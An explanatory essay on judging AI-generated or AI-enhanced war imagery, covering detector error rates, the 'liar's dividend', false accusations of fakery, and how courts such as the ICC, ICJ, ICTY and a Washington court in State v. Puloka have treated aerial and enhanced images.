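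Running a second detector can help considerably. Ali checked 400 images with four detectors and OpenAI's watermark checker. At least one of the five tools flagged 98% of the fakes, but also 28% of the real photographs. Requiring flags from at least two tools cut false alarms to 2% and still caught 91.5% of the fakes, which raised the ratio of the two rates from 3.5 to about 46. Requiring three flags produced no false alarms among 200 real photographs, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.8%, so the ratio isn't infinite.

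These results may not hold for satellite images, because they come from everyday photographs and one generator, which at least one of the detectors appears to have been trained on. The examiner also can't multiply the detectors' ratios together unless their errors are independent. At Oak Ridge, four of the five detectors raised the most false alarms on the same collection of real images, so two flags on a hazy picture may both be caused by the haze. The Forensic Science Regulator warns against this kind of double-counting.

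### What a report can say

SWGDE's *Best Practices for Image Authentication* (2025) advises examiners to begin with two competing propositions, for example, that the image is authentic and that it is not. For a strike picture, the propositions should be more specific. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (2026) points out that some phone cameras now use generative AI to fill in detail when zooming, including on faces and licence plates, so a detector might correctly find AI in a photograph of a real event. "A model generated the whole scene" and "someone added a launcher" should be separate propositions, because evidence for one may not support the other.

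A report based on the DINOv3-based detector might say:

> The detector flagged this image. In a published test, it flagged 716 of 1,000 wholly synthetic images and 67 of 1,000 real ones, so it was roughly ten times as likely to flag a wholly synthetic image as a real one. The test did not cover this satellite or region, so the true ratio here may be quite different. This result does not show how likely the image is to be fake.

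The report should also name the detector's version, describe the file and any processing, and give the score and the threshold above which the detector flags an image. It shouldn't say that the image is "92% fake" or that a detector "confirmed" a forgery. Amped Software's *deepfake forensics workflow for image analysis* (2026) describes AI detection tools as excellent for sorting large numbers of images but "not forensically reliable as standalone evidence". Amped sells such a tool, so this statement goes against its commercial interest.

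The most useful further test is to run the detector on real images that resemble the disputed one. An investigator could take 100 archive images from the same satellite, region and season and process them as the disputed image was processed. If the detector flags 30, a flag on the disputed image is very weak evidence that it is fake, because the detector can be at most about three times as likely to flag a fake as a real image. If it flags none, the false-alarm rate is probably below 4%, but the investigator still needs to know how often the detector catches relevant fakes.

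A flag from detection software is a reason to look for the original file and an independent image of the same place. If a localisation tool marks the supposed launcher, the investigator should check that spot first. If the launcher is missing from an image another satellite took minutes earlier, that would be much stronger evidence than either tool's output.

A clean result needs the same caution. In the hardest test, the DINOv3-based detector passed 933 of 1,000 real images and 284 of 1,000 fakes, so a real image was only about three times as likely to pass as a fake one. SWGDE warns that a skilled forger can alter a single image without leaving traces an examiner can detect, and recommends examining a series of images or a video instead.

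## Answering a claim that a genuine image is fake

A clean result from a detector can't prove that a picture is genuine, so someone who wants to dismiss a real picture can keep calling it AI-generated. The American law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend" in 2018. They argued that once people know how convincing fakes can be, a person caught on a genuine recording can plausibly deny it.

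The tactic of dismissing genuine evidence as fake predates generative AI. In 2017, Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, tried to discredit an Amnesty International report by saying, "You can forge anything these days." Generative AI has made that excuse more believable because more can now be forged.

### What experiments have found

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians can keep support by calling a true story false. They ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults, who read or watched a real story about one of four former politicians saying something offensive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw an invented response calling the story false. This response either stressed how hard it is to know what is true or blamed the politician's opponents. The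 table shows how much each version changed support for the politician, in standard deviations, compared with no response.

| False claim | Written story (four experiments combined) | Video, February 2021 | Video, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stressing uncertainty | +0.17 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Blaming opponents | +0.21 | No clear effect | +0.14 |

A single false claim produced meaningful gains for the politician. In the first experiment, 44% of participants who read a story without a response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a false claim.

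Politicians' false denials were less effective against video than against text, perhaps because people trust video more. But the denials also differed. A politician shown on video had to claim that somebody had made a deepfake, which may be harder to believe than a claim that a written story is wrong. The last experiments took place in November 2022, before most people had used an AI image generator.

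The remaining experiment compared the false claim with an apology and a plain denial. The false claim won 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology, but not clearly more than the denial. Some of the dividend may therefore be the benefit liars have always gained from denial. In a further experiment, the same researchers found that a fact-check can eliminate the gain.

A newer experiment found a large effect for video. In *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, allegedly while drunk. Participants then read either an apology from the politician or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 after the false claim, but 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology.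 Participants who read the false claim were also more likely to think someone had manipulated the clip.

The experiment had no group that saw the clip without a response, so it can't separate the benefit of lying from the harm of apologising, which meant admitting to being drunk. An exploratory analysis by Grohmann and colleagues suggests that doubts about the video accounted for only about a sixth of the difference. Most participants were students, and none could vote for either politician.

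None of these experiments concerned a war, where people may have stronger reasons to believe one side. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) examined two cases from Sudan's civil war. In July 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that a leaked recording of him was AI-generated. The recording was genuine, and 91% of 105 popular replies to his post expressed distrust. Many commenters argued that AI could not yet imitate several people talking over each other, but it now can.

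The other false claim, made by supporters of Sudan's army, was much more successful. They said that the rival commander known as Hemedti was dead and that videos of him were fake. In a survey of 378 people who had since seen a video of him, only 53% believed it was real. Mohamed argues that people in both cases judged mostly by their politics and their opinion of the speaker. Social media replies are weak evidence of what a population thinks, but the contrast between the two cases suggests that a false claim works best on people who want it to be true.

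### The pictures from Minab

The photograph of small graves that Iran's foreign minister posted after the school strike was genuine, although some opposition accounts called it AI-generated. False pictures of the same funeral also circulated. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, examined one and found that the framed photographs beside two of the bodies were identical. A grieving man's hand also blended slightly into the fabric around it. Detection software gave the fake a 97% probability of being AI-generated, but the identical frames are better evidence because any reader can check them.

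People who make fake pictures of a real event may sympathize with the victims. The X account that apparently first posted one AI-generated Minab picture, on 3 March, later said it had shared the picture "symbolically" to reflect the scale of the tragedy. But anyone who wanted to deny the deaths could then point to a picture that was in fact fake.

Rigot describes a similar case from April 2026, when the pro-Israel commentator Eyal Yakoby posted an AI-generated picture of blood-soaked streets in Tehran and said it showed the Iranian government's killing of protesters in January. The killings were real, but the fake helped the government argue that all the evidence of them was suspect.

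By July, President Trump was casting doubt on pictures from Minab as well. Senate Democrats had written to demand the release of the military's investigation, and Trey Yingst of Fox News asked Trump about it in a White House interview on 14 July. *Trump Still Won’t Admit the US Is Responsible* (DeCamp, 2026) quotes him as replying that, with so many missiles in the air, he did not see "how anybody could say that we shot it". *Trump Shrugs Off Minab Strike That Killed Over 100 Children* (Zhang, 2026) reports that he also suggested that photographs of American munitions at the school "are AI".

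It is not clear which pictures Trump meant. Democracy Now!'s *Trump Says Images of Bombed Iran School Could Be “AI”* (2026) says the remark was about images of the destruction. This matters because a fake photograph of a missile fragment would slightly weaken the case against the United States, while a fake photograph of rubble would have little bearing on who fired. Neither would discredit the satellite images, the video of a Tomahawk or his own military's preliminary finding.

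Trump was also much better placed than his critics to settle the question. The US military has launch records and target files, so his government could have released evidence that no American missile was aimed at the compound, if such evidence existed. A claim that an image is fake deserves less weight when the person making it controls better evidence and keeps it secret.

### How an innocent oddity becomes an accusation

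Saeed Ismail was 22 when the war displaced him from northern Gaza. When he went online to raise money to feed his family, accounts on the social network Bluesky accused him of being an AI creation because the embroidered text on his blanket was garbled. He spent hours arguing that he was a real person. Rigot explains that misspelled English is common on mass-produced textiles in places where people use it as decoration.

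His accusers were following common advice. *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation* (Tuquero, 2026), a guide from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, lists distorted text as a possible sign of AI. It also suggests being suspicious of clips of about eight seconds or less, because some video generators can't make longer ones, and of major events filmed from only one angle. But the genuine video of a missile hitting the compound in Minab lasted seven seconds. These clues are reasonable grounds for looking further, but they aren't proof. Tuquero also warns about false accusations, such as a claim that a *New York Times* photograph of crowds in Tehran, taken by a photojournalist, was AI-generated.

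An oddity is evidence of fakery only if it is more common in fake pictures than in genuine ones, and people who search a picture for anything strange will usually find something. Suppose there are 20 kinds of oddity, each of which appears by chance in 5% of genuine pictures. If they occur independently, about 64% of genuine pictures (1 − 0.95²⁰) will contain at least one. Thousands of hostile viewers may look at a picture of a strike, and only one of them has to notice an oddity to claim that the picture is fake.

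Someone can also add the oddity on purpose. In April 2024, unknown people used AI to add a third leg to a photograph of an injured man at Al Shifa Hospital in Gaza, and the altered version then circulated as proof that pictures of Palestinian victims were fake. The open-source investigator Tal Hagin traced the original, in which the man had two legs, but the altered version kept circulating. A defect in one copy doesn't discredit the picture unless it is also in the earliest copy.

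Well-meant enhancement can do the same damage. The sharpened photograph of the US pilot in Kuwait had a missing finger and a Google AI watermark, so a reader who called it AI-made would have been partly right, but wrong to conclude that no pilot had landed there. If a newsroom sharpens a genuine photograph of a bombed school and publishes only that version, anyone who wants to deny the bombing can make the same argument.

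People sometimes call a picture fake when they really object to how someone is using it as evidence. A video from May 2025 showed Palestinians cheering as they queued at an aid site run by the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, a group backed by the United States and Israel. Critics called it AI-generated, but the forensics expert Hany Farid found no sign of that. Rigot regards the footage as real but its message, that Palestinians welcomed the foundation, as deceptive. The critics' case would have been stronger had they pointed out that hungry people may cheer for food whatever they think of those distributing it.

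Teaching people to spot fakes can also make them distrust real pictures. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) reports that well-designed training avoids this problem. Courses should therefore test students on real pictures as well as fakes.

### A fair way to settle the dispute

*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026) proposes a procedure for the International Criminal Court that also works, with small changes, for a newsroom or a legislator. The person relying on a picture first explains where it came from, how it was preserved and any known use of AI on it. They have to show more when the picture is more important, so a background photograph needs less support than the only picture of a supposed weapons store.

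The challenger then has to give a specific reason for doubt, but doesn't have to prove that the picture is fake. Acceptable reasons include a watermark, metadata that contradicts the publisher's account, or several versions of the picture that don't match. Saying that videos can be deepfaked is not enough, because that applies equally to every video. A screenshot of a detector's score is not enough either, since detectors often flag real images. Venezuela's claim about the first boat-strike video relied on a chatbot's description of the explosion, so it would probably not have met this standard.

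If someone gives a specific reason for calling an image fake, whoever holds the image supplies the best available file and its history, and an independent investigator tests both sides' claims. Suppose a critic of the Minab graves photograph had said that two of the graves were exact copies. The photographer could provide the original and the frames taken before and after it. The investigator could compare the two graves in the original, then look for other photographers' pictures of the cemetery and satellite images of the ground before and after the burials. If the graves were exact copies only in a version from social media, someone had probably altered that version.

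The finding should be as specific as the challenge. An investigator might conclude that the photograph shows real graves at that cemetery but doesn't establish who fired the missile. If one part of a picture is false, the investigator should identify that part and say whether the rest still supports the claim.

### Victims who have no original

A false accusation takes seconds to write, while a proper answer can take days and require an expert. Dashti notes that governments and other large institutions often have the time and expertise to respond, but witnesses, local journalists and defence teams may not. A procedure that made victims answer every accusation would reward whoever made the most accusations. Requiring accusers to give a specific reason helps, because Ismail could then have ignored anyone who merely said that he looked artificial. He would still have had to answer the claim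 about garbled text, but an investigator who knew local textiles could have dismissed it quickly.

Many witnesses can't produce an original. During the Iranian government's crackdown in January 2026, guards at checkpoints searched phones and detained people who had protest footage on them, so deleting the original was a sensible precaution. People in Shiraz sent the human rights group WITNESS photographs of blood on a pavement. The photographs showed only the ground, because raising the phone might have exposed the photographer. Such pictures lack the landmarks an investigator would use to find the location.

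Dashti would treat missing Content Credentials as neutral, especially for pictures from war zones. But the same proposal lists a missing original file among the reasons that can justify a closer review. Almost every picture copied from social media lacks its original, so this criterion would exclude very few challenges. It would be fairer to ask for the original file when it is missing, without counting its absence against a witness who has a good explanation. The investigator can then rely on other evidence, such as hospital records or people who were there.

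A trusted organisation can also examine an original privately and publish its conclusions without naming the photographer. Rigot recommends apps such as ProofMode and Tella, which let witnesses encrypt their recordings and control the identifying data attached to them. These apps help only people who installed them beforehand, and a guard who finds one on a phone may arrest the owner for having it.

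### What forgers could gain

If readers presume that a picture is genuine until someone finds a defect, a forger only has to avoid obvious defects. The SalamPix pictures seemed to come from a respectable source by the time they reached newsrooms. DW reports that the broadcaster RTL received some through the Dutch agency ANP, so even a careful reader might have presumed they were genuine.

But rejecting a vague accusation doesn't require accepting the picture. A picture that nobody has checked is unverified, whether or not anyone has called it fake. A challenge also doesn't have to concern the pixels. Dashti accepts a lack of corroboration for a central piece of evidence, or a source's record of spreading manipulated material, as a specific reason for doubt. Even a flawless picture from SalamPix would give specific reason for doubt under that standard.

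The burden should also depend on who holds the evidence. Dashti would ask less of a challenger when the other side controls the original file. A government that publishes drone footage to justify a strike normally has the full recording and the resources to authenticate it, while the dead man's family may have only the clip on social media. The family should be able to trigger a review by pointing out that the clip starts too late or that its source is unclear. If the government then refuses to show the original even to an independent examiner, outsiders have good reason to give the clip little weight. This reasoning does not apply to a witness who deleted a file at a checkpoint.

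## Using the imagery in courts and official inquiries

Some courts and official inquiries can order a government to hand over the original file behind an image used to justify a strike. Others depend on the government's cooperation almost as much as a newspaper, which can do little if the government refuses its request. Courts and inquiries also differ in how strong the evidence has to be.

### Standards of proof and access to originals

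| Forum | Standard of proof | Power to obtain originals |
|---|---|---|
| Military inquiry | In a US Army fact-finding inquiry, more evidence for a finding than against it | Can get files from the force's own systems |
| UN fact-finding mission | Usually "reasonable grounds to believe" | None; a state can ignore its requests |
| International Criminal Court (ICC) | Reasonable grounds for an arrest warrant, substantial grounds to send a case to trial, beyond reasonable doubt to convict | Member states must cooperate, but can resist on national security grounds |
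| International Court of Justice (ICJ) | No fixed standard; "fully conclusive" evidence for the gravest allegations | Can ask the parties for documents, but cannot enforce the request |
| National courts | Beyond reasonable doubt or similar in criminal trials; in many countries, more likely than not in civil ones | Can order production, though governments may claim secrecy |

A military inquiry usually has the best access to evidence. The general investigating the Minab strike could question the officers involved and look at the target file, while the UN mission that studied the same strike could not make the Pentagon hand over anything. But the general's inquiry reports to the armed forces whose conduct it is examining, and they decide how much to publish.

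The ICC tries individuals and requires stronger evidence as a case advances. The United States, Israel, Iran and Russia have not joined the court, so they have no general duty to give it their drone footage.

Choo (2024), in *Reconstructing Hidden International Humanitarian Law Violations Through Digital Forensics*, cites the ICJ's judgments in the genocide cases that Bosnia and Croatia brought over the Yugoslav wars. The judges would infer genocidal intent from a pattern of conduct only if no other inference was reasonable. Choo calls the standard for genocide almost insurmountable.

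National courts have sometimes viewed the footage used in deciding on a strike. In September 2009, a German colonel, Georg Klein, ordered an attack on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized near Kunduz, Afghanistan. The bombs killed dozens of civilians, and relatives sued Germany for compensation. A court in Bonn viewed the thermal video from the American aircraft and dismissed the claim in December 2013, partly because the people on the ground appeared only as dots. Sharpening the video might have shown the judges more, but it would have made the video worse evidence of what anyone could have seen that night.

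### The ICC's test

Article 69(4) of the Rome Statute lets ICC judges rule on the relevance or admissibility of any evidence, taking into account its probative value (how much it helps to prove something) and any prejudice to a fair trial or to "a fair evaluation of the testimony of a witness". Admissibility is whether a court will consider an item at all, and weight is how much the item counts if it does.

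Suppose a commander on trial for bombing a hospital offers an AI-sharpened drone image that appears to show a rocket launcher in the car park. The image is relevant because a launcher would make it more likely that the enemy was using the hospital. Its probative value depends on whether the launcher is visible in the original recording. If only the sharpened version shows it, the image proves very little. The image may also cause prejudice. For example, a nurse called as a witness may start to doubt her memory of an empty car park after seeing it. The judges weigh the probative value against the prejudice.

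Judges at the International Criminal Court (ICC) will often admit an AI-processed image. ICC trials have no jury to protect from misleading evidence, and several trial chambers have put off most decisions about admissibility or weight until the final judgment. That saves time during the trial, but lawyers may argue over an image for years without knowing whether the judges will rely on it.

### Aerial images in the Srebrenica trials

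The leading cases on aerial images come from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosniak men and boys after capturing Srebrenica. They later dug up mass graves and moved the bodies to hide the crime. American aerial images showed where and roughly when the earth had been disturbed.

Faliq dates the first reported use of satellite data in international criminal proceedings to 2004, in the trials of the Bosnian Serb generals Radislav Krstić and Ratko Mladić, but that date fits neither trial. The trial judgment against Krstić, which relied on aerial images, came on 2 August 2001, and Mladić's trial didn't begin until 2012. The confusion may come from Krstić's appeal, which the tribunal decided in 2004.

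In Krstić's case, the images supported physical evidence. Investigators had exhumed the graves, and a forensic report on the soil indicated that the bodies had been moved to other sites. *Battlefield Evidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Warfare* (Wells, 2025) recounts that Judge Patricia Wald later called the American images the "most astounding" evidence in the case. The tribunal relied on aerial images again in January 2005, when it convicted the officers Vidoje Blagojević and Dragan Jokić.

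Later defendants challenged the images more directly. In the trial of Vujadin Popović and other officers, the defence objected that someone had removed dates from the images. It also cited images that had misled the Security Council about weapons of mass destruction, apparently a reference to Colin Powell's presentation on Iraq. The judges admitted the Srebrenica images. In their June 2010 judgment, they held that the images still had weight despite the missing dates, because extensive expert evidence supported them.

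Zdravko Tolimir, a Bosnian Serb general, raised a problem closer to the one AI creates. The court had no evidence of how the United States had made or edited the images, or whether the prosecution had received them in their original form. The judges still accepted the images in December 2012, because expert reports and other evidence supported what the images showed.

The ICC was stricter about timing when it convicted the Congolese militia commander Bosco Ntaganda in July 2019. It found images taken more than a month after an attack "of limited use" for showing what the attack had destroyed, because something else could have caused the damage in the meantime.

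### The Leiden Guidelines and AI-filled detail

Researchers at Leiden University turned these and other rulings into a set of principles, the Leiden Guidelines (2022). The guidelines cover cases up to December 2021 and do not claim to be comprehensive or to represent current best practice. No court has to follow them, but they conveniently summarize what judges have accepted.

The Leiden Guidelines' *Aerial and Satellite Images* chapter contains six principles, numbered C1 to C6. C3 follows Ntaganda's case in asking for images from around the time of the event. Under C4, images can corroborate other evidence, as they did with the graves. Most of the argument about AI concerns the last two:

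- **C5:** Poor authentication reduces an image's weight but does not make it inadmissible. A lack of information about how someone created the image does not necessarily reduce its probative value either.
- **C6:** With adequate support from a witness or expert, judges should treat an image as authentic and reliable and give it due weight.

Faliq doubts that these principles suit images with AI-filled detail, and the Tolimir ruling shows why. An expert in that case could confirm the location shown in an image by matching roads and buildings, which was useful because the same photograph showed the disputed ground. If a super-resolution model has processed the photograph, it may have kept the roads accurate but invented a trench beside them. The expert's evidence would still establish the location, but not that the trench existed. Under C6, a judge might nevertheless treat the whole image as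 reliable.

At Srebrenica, investigators dug at the sites identified in the images and found bodies. An AI-enhanced image that led them to the same graves would have been just as useful, despite its invented pixels. The guidelines work badly when the detail added by AI is itself the proof and nobody can visit the site.

C5's rule on admissibility seems sound even for AI-processed imagery, because professional judges can admit an enhanced image and give it almost no weight, while excluding it might keep out something useful. But C5's passage about missing information needs to change. A court should not give weight to a detail that may come from a model unless someone can say what the original recording shows at that spot. The expert support that C6 requires should also cover the disputed detail, not just the location.

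### State v. Puloka

The best-known ruling on AI enhancement comes from a murder case in the US state of Washington. Prosecutors accused Joshua Puloka of killing three people outside a bar near Seattle in September 2021. He said he had acted in self-defence, and his lawyers wanted to show the jury an AI-enhanced version of a bystander's phone video.

A videographer, Richard Noble, had processed the video with AI software from Topaz Labs, which sharpened it and smoothed its edges. The new version had about 16 times as many pixels as the original. Grant Fredericks, a forensic video analyst who testified for the prosecution, said the software had added details that were not in the original and removed others.

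Washington's courts apply the Frye test, named after a 1923 case about an early lie detector. Under this test, a new scientific method must have gained general acceptance among experts in the relevant field. Puloka's lawyers had to show that forensic video analysts accepted this kind of enhancement, but could not. Noble made videos for a living and had no forensic training. He did not know what material the developers had used to train the models, or whether the models used generative AI.

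Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced video on 29 March 2024, though the parties could still use the original. He wrote that the software used opaque methods to represent what the model "thinks" should be shown. He also feared that the enhanced video would muddle the eyewitness testimony and that the lawyers would argue at length about how the software worked.

A trial judge's decision does not bind other courts, so the ruling does not ban AI enhancement, even in Washington. A tool with published error rates on similar videos, presented by a trained analyst, might pass the Frye test in a few years. The ICC has no equivalent test, and its judges would be more likely to admit the video and then decide how much weight to give it.

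McCullough's reasons still apply to a war-crimes trial heard by judges without a jury. Nobody could explain which parts of the video came from the camera, and judges need to know that as much as jurors do.

### The proposed American rules

The committee that drafts the US Federal Rules of Evidence has considered AI output and deepfakes separately. Its proposed Rule 707 would cover machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness. This evidence would have to meet the conditions that Rule 702 sets for expert testimony, including that it rest on sufficient data and a reliable method, reliably applied. The rule would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments.

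Rule 707 would have made little difference in a case like Puloka's, where a witness explained the processing. It would matter more if a lawyer offered an image that targeting software had labeled "launcher" and called only a clerk to confirm that the printout was genuine.

The judiciary published proposed Rule 707 in August 2025 and took comments until 16 February 2026. The rule is not in force. If the committees approve it, it would still need the approval of the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and Congress would then have time to block it. On the usual timetable, it could not take effect before 1 December 2027.

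The committee discussed the deepfake proposal, a draft Rule 901(c), in May 2025. It decided not to publish the draft for comment but to keep it ready in case deepfakes became a serious problem in federal courts. Under the draft, a party that called an item an AI fake would first have to produce enough evidence to support a finding that it was fake. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. As in the procedure that Dashti proposes for the ICC, a bare accusation would not be enough to start an inquiry.

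Under the existing Rule 901, whoever offers a picture needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it authentic. Someone who was there can often provide this by testifying that the picture shows what they saw. That works poorly for a drone image, because there may be no witness who saw the scene except through the drone's camera.

### The pictures Israel showed the ICJ

On 12 January 2024, Israel's lawyers showed maps, videos and annotated images to the International Court of Justice. They were opposing South Africa's request for emergency orders in its case accusing Israel of genocide in Gaza. Forensic Architecture's *An Assessment of Visual Material Presented by the Israeli Legal Team* (2024) concluded that the lawyers had misrepresented this material eight times.

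Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, checked whether anyone had tampered with each image, whether the labels were correct, and whether the image supported what the lawyers said about it. One of its researchers told the Columbia Journalism Review that the group traced each visual to its source and made simple 3D models to test claims about where attacks came from. The eight problems it found were wrong labels and misleading descriptions, which no deepfake detector would have caught.

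One satellite image had a red mark around what the lawyers called evidence of a rocket launch beside a water desalination plant. Forensic Architecture located the spot and found a hole about 7 metres wide. The researchers calculated from its shadow that it was about 2 metres deep. They concluded it was probably a crater from an Israeli bomb weighing 500 to 1,000 pounds, because it matched other craters across Gaza.

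That is good evidence that the label was wrong. Fighters might still have fired rockets from the site, and Israel might have bombed it for that reason. But the lawyers offered the mark as evidence of a launch, and a bomb crater doesn't prove there was one.

Another image came from a drone video that the Israeli military had published in November 2023. The lawyers said it showed a militant with a grenade launcher entering Al-Quds Hospital. Forensic Architecture watched the whole video and did not see him enter. The military had also marked two buildings as part of the hospital that did not belong to it. One had a sweet shop on the ground floor, and neither had the red crescent that marked the roofs of the three real hospital buildings. A former senior official of Gaza's health ministry confirmed the hospital's actual boundary. He was not a neutral witness, but the signs and roofs can be checked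 independently.

The lawyers also said that Hamas had fired "from near, and from within" the hospital. The video supports the presence of a fighter nearby. The difference between "near" and "within" matters legally because a hospital loses its protection only if someone uses it to commit acts harmful to the enemy, and normally only after a warning. Moving the boundary by two buildings could therefore make a fighter in the street appear to be within the hospital, and so support an argument for attacking it.

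The critique is weaker on the tunnel at Al-Shifa Hospital. Israel's lawyers said it ran for hundreds of metres under the hospital, which Forensic Architecture called misleading because the press release that supplied the image gave a length of 55 metres. But two weeks before the critique appeared, a *New York Times* investigation reported that the tunnel was at least 700 feet (about 213 metres) long and extended beyond the hospital. The lawyers may have exaggerated how much of it lay under the hospital, but the press release was not the best measure of its length.

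Their statement that "hospitals have not been bombed" is much harder to defend. Forensic Architecture found visual evidence of 11 direct strikes on Al-Shifa alone, none of them where the military said the tunnel ran.

The ICJ did not rule on any of this. It issued its order on 26 January 2024, a month before the critique, and at that stage had to decide only whether the rights South Africa claimed were plausible, not whether Israel had committed genocide. Just Security's *Between Rhetoric and Effects* describes the Court's approach to the facts as a strategy of legal ambiguity, so it is hard to tell whether the images influenced the judges.

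Choo argues that this kind of forensic work should be among the Court's main ways of finding facts. It could help in a final judgment, where Israel might explain damage to hospitals by saying that fighters were inside them. That explanation would lose some support if the images do not show fighters. But South Africa would still have to prove genocidal intent, and showing that Israel's slides were wrong would not be enough.

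### Why military images are hard to use as evidence

Armed forces often have the only footage of a strike. Wells describes how a French drone in Mali filmed fighters from the Russian mercenary company Wagner burying bodies near a base that French troops had just left. Accounts sympathetic to Wagner then blamed the French for a massacre. Without the drone footage, investigators might have found a real grave and been wrong about who buried the bodies.

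Soldiers do not collect images with a trial in mind. According to Wells, a unit searching a site may have only five to ten minutes there, and its priority is to finish the mission safely. The records often omit who collected an item and exactly where. This leaves a gap in the chain of custody, the documented sequence of people and systems that held the evidence. For drone footage, the gap may come later, when one unit copies a clip for a briefing and nobody records the source file.

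Almost all of this material is classified. Under the usual rule between intelligence services, a state that receives an image also needs the supplier's permission to share it. In May 2006, the ICTY's appeals judges set aside an order that would have made the United States and NATO produce intercepted communications sought by a Yugoslav general, Dragoljub Ojdanić. A request may therefore fail if it goes to a government that has the image but got it from someone else.

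The supplier of imagery also chooses which images a court sees. In an ICTY transcript from Popović's trial, an investigator confirmed that the United States had sent a split aerial image in response to his request. The defence could question him about that image, but he could say little about images the United States had not sent.

AI adds processing that the people in court may know nothing about. Wells discusses a scenario in which one AI system steers a drone, decides when to film and sharpens the images, while further tools recognise faces and add biometric data from other sensors. If four such steps each introduced a serious error into 5% of images, independently of the others, about 19% of the final images (1 − 0.95⁴) would contain at least one. An expert on any one step could still truthfully call it 95% reliable.

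The lawyers Makayla Beitler and Eric Talbot Jensen suggest calling a separate expert for each system. That would help only if someone also tested the whole sequence, because an error in the sharpening could cause errors in the face recognition that follows. The former US judge Paul Grimm and the researcher Maura Grossman argue that a judge need not understand how a model works if independent testing has shown it to be reliable. This standard is sensible for a commercial product, but a secret military system may have been tested only by the armed force itself, and perhaps in a different country and season from the strike.

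A Ukrainian case shows that military footage can still lead to a conviction. In June 2022, a Ukrainian reconnaissance drone filmed an attack on a couple's car near Izium, and then Russian soldiers throwing the wounded husband into a ditch. Police interviewed the victims and collected shell casings after Ukraine recaptured the area. They also found intercepted calls in which a Russian soldier told his wife and a friend that he had killed a man, in circumstances that matched the video. A court convicted the company commander, Klim Kerzhaev, and sentenced him to 15 years.

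The footage was only one part of a strong case, and a member of the Ukrainian brigade involved testified at the trial. But the court tried Kerzhaev in his absence, so the case is weaker evidence of how well such footage would withstand a determined challenge from a defendant in the courtroom.

### What a court can do when a state keeps the original secret

Judges can examine an image in private. The Rome Statute allows closed hearings to protect national security, and some national courts appoint a lawyer with security clearance to represent the excluded party's interests. Witnesses can testify from behind a screen or with a disguised voice. Private review works well for checking whether a published clip matches the original, but less well for deciding whether a blurred shape is a launcher, because the defence's expert may be the most likely to notice a mistake.

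A written summary discloses less than the image itself, but it is also weaker evidence. After a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, the United States said that its intelligence showed where the missile had come from. It gave Dutch investigators a written statement but declined to release the satellite images for the trial. The court could still convict three men in November 2022 because it also had intercepted calls, photographs and videos. If the secret image is the only evidence, a written statement that it shows a launcher only repeats the disputed claim. A better summary would include whether the launcher was visible before any AI processing.

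The court could instead appoint its own expert, who would receive the original image and the software under a duty of secrecy. The expert could rerun the enhancement and report whether the disputed object appears each time. This would protect the state's methods better than an open hearing and give the judges an independent answer, but the state would still have to agree to give the expert access.

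If the state refuses all disclosure, judges may draw an adverse inference, meaning they assume the missing evidence would have hurt the side that withheld it. The ICJ has been reluctant to do this. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the United Kingdom refused to produce naval orders, citing secrecy, and the Court drew no conclusion against it. The Court also allowed the United Kingdom to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, because the mines that had damaged British ships lay in Albanian waters, where Albania controlled access to direct evidence. The same reasoning could help a country whose opponent holds the only drone footage of a strike.

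A court can also be at fault for not trying to get the original. In *Ciorap v. Moldova (No. 5)*, the European Court of Human Rights found a violation after national authorities used an incomplete and possibly manipulated copy of a video of alleged ill-treatment, according to the Asser Institute's *Assessment of digital evidence*.

Adverse inferences are dangerous in a criminal trial, because the defendant may have no control over the evidence being withheld. A drone pilot should not go to prison because the defence ministry refused to release footage that might have cleared him. In June 2008, ICC judges halted the case against the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga because prosecutors were withholding more than 200 documents that might have helped him. The prosecutors had promised their suppliers, mainly the UN, to keep the documents confidential. The trial went ahead the following January,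 after the suppliers had agreed to let the judges see them.

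## Deciding what a state should disclose with its imagery

A court often sees the original image only years after the strike, if at all. A government could release much of the same material, or show it to an independent reviewer, soon after it publishes the picture. People who call for "transparency" may be asking for any of four things, some much riskier to release than others.

### Four kinds of disclosure

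A government can disclose that AI processed the image. It can also release the unprocessed original, the processing record (the software, its settings, the labels it added and the time of each step), or other evidence behind the strike, such as the target file or an intercepted call. The table lists suggested recipients for each disclosure. A cleared reviewer is someone with a security clearance who works outside the chain of command that ordered the strike.

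| What the state discloses | Public | Legislators | Court or cleared reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| That AI was used, and for what | A notice on the picture itself | The same notice | The same notice |
| The unprocessed original | A coarser copy, or the full one later | The full recording, in private | The file itself |
| The processing record | A short summary | Dates, labels and confidence scores | The full log and access to the software |
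| The other evidence | What kind of evidence it is, and how old | A classified briefing | The documents, without informants' names if possible |

The easiest disclosure is a notice that AI was used, but this means little by itself because "AI-enhanced" could describe an image with slightly less noise or one to which the software added a missile launcher that wasn't there. A better notice specifies the processing step and its effect on the image, for example, "We enlarged this frame with AI. The markings on the vehicle are estimates."

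The original image shows what enhancement added, but it may not explain the decision to strike. In a July letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026), 25 Democratic senators cited press reports that an analyst had noticed in 2019 that the Minab site seemed to have become a school. The analyst recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the database planners used for targets. Staff then reviewed the site several more times without updating that database. The target file and its history should show these events, which no photograph of the school would reveal.

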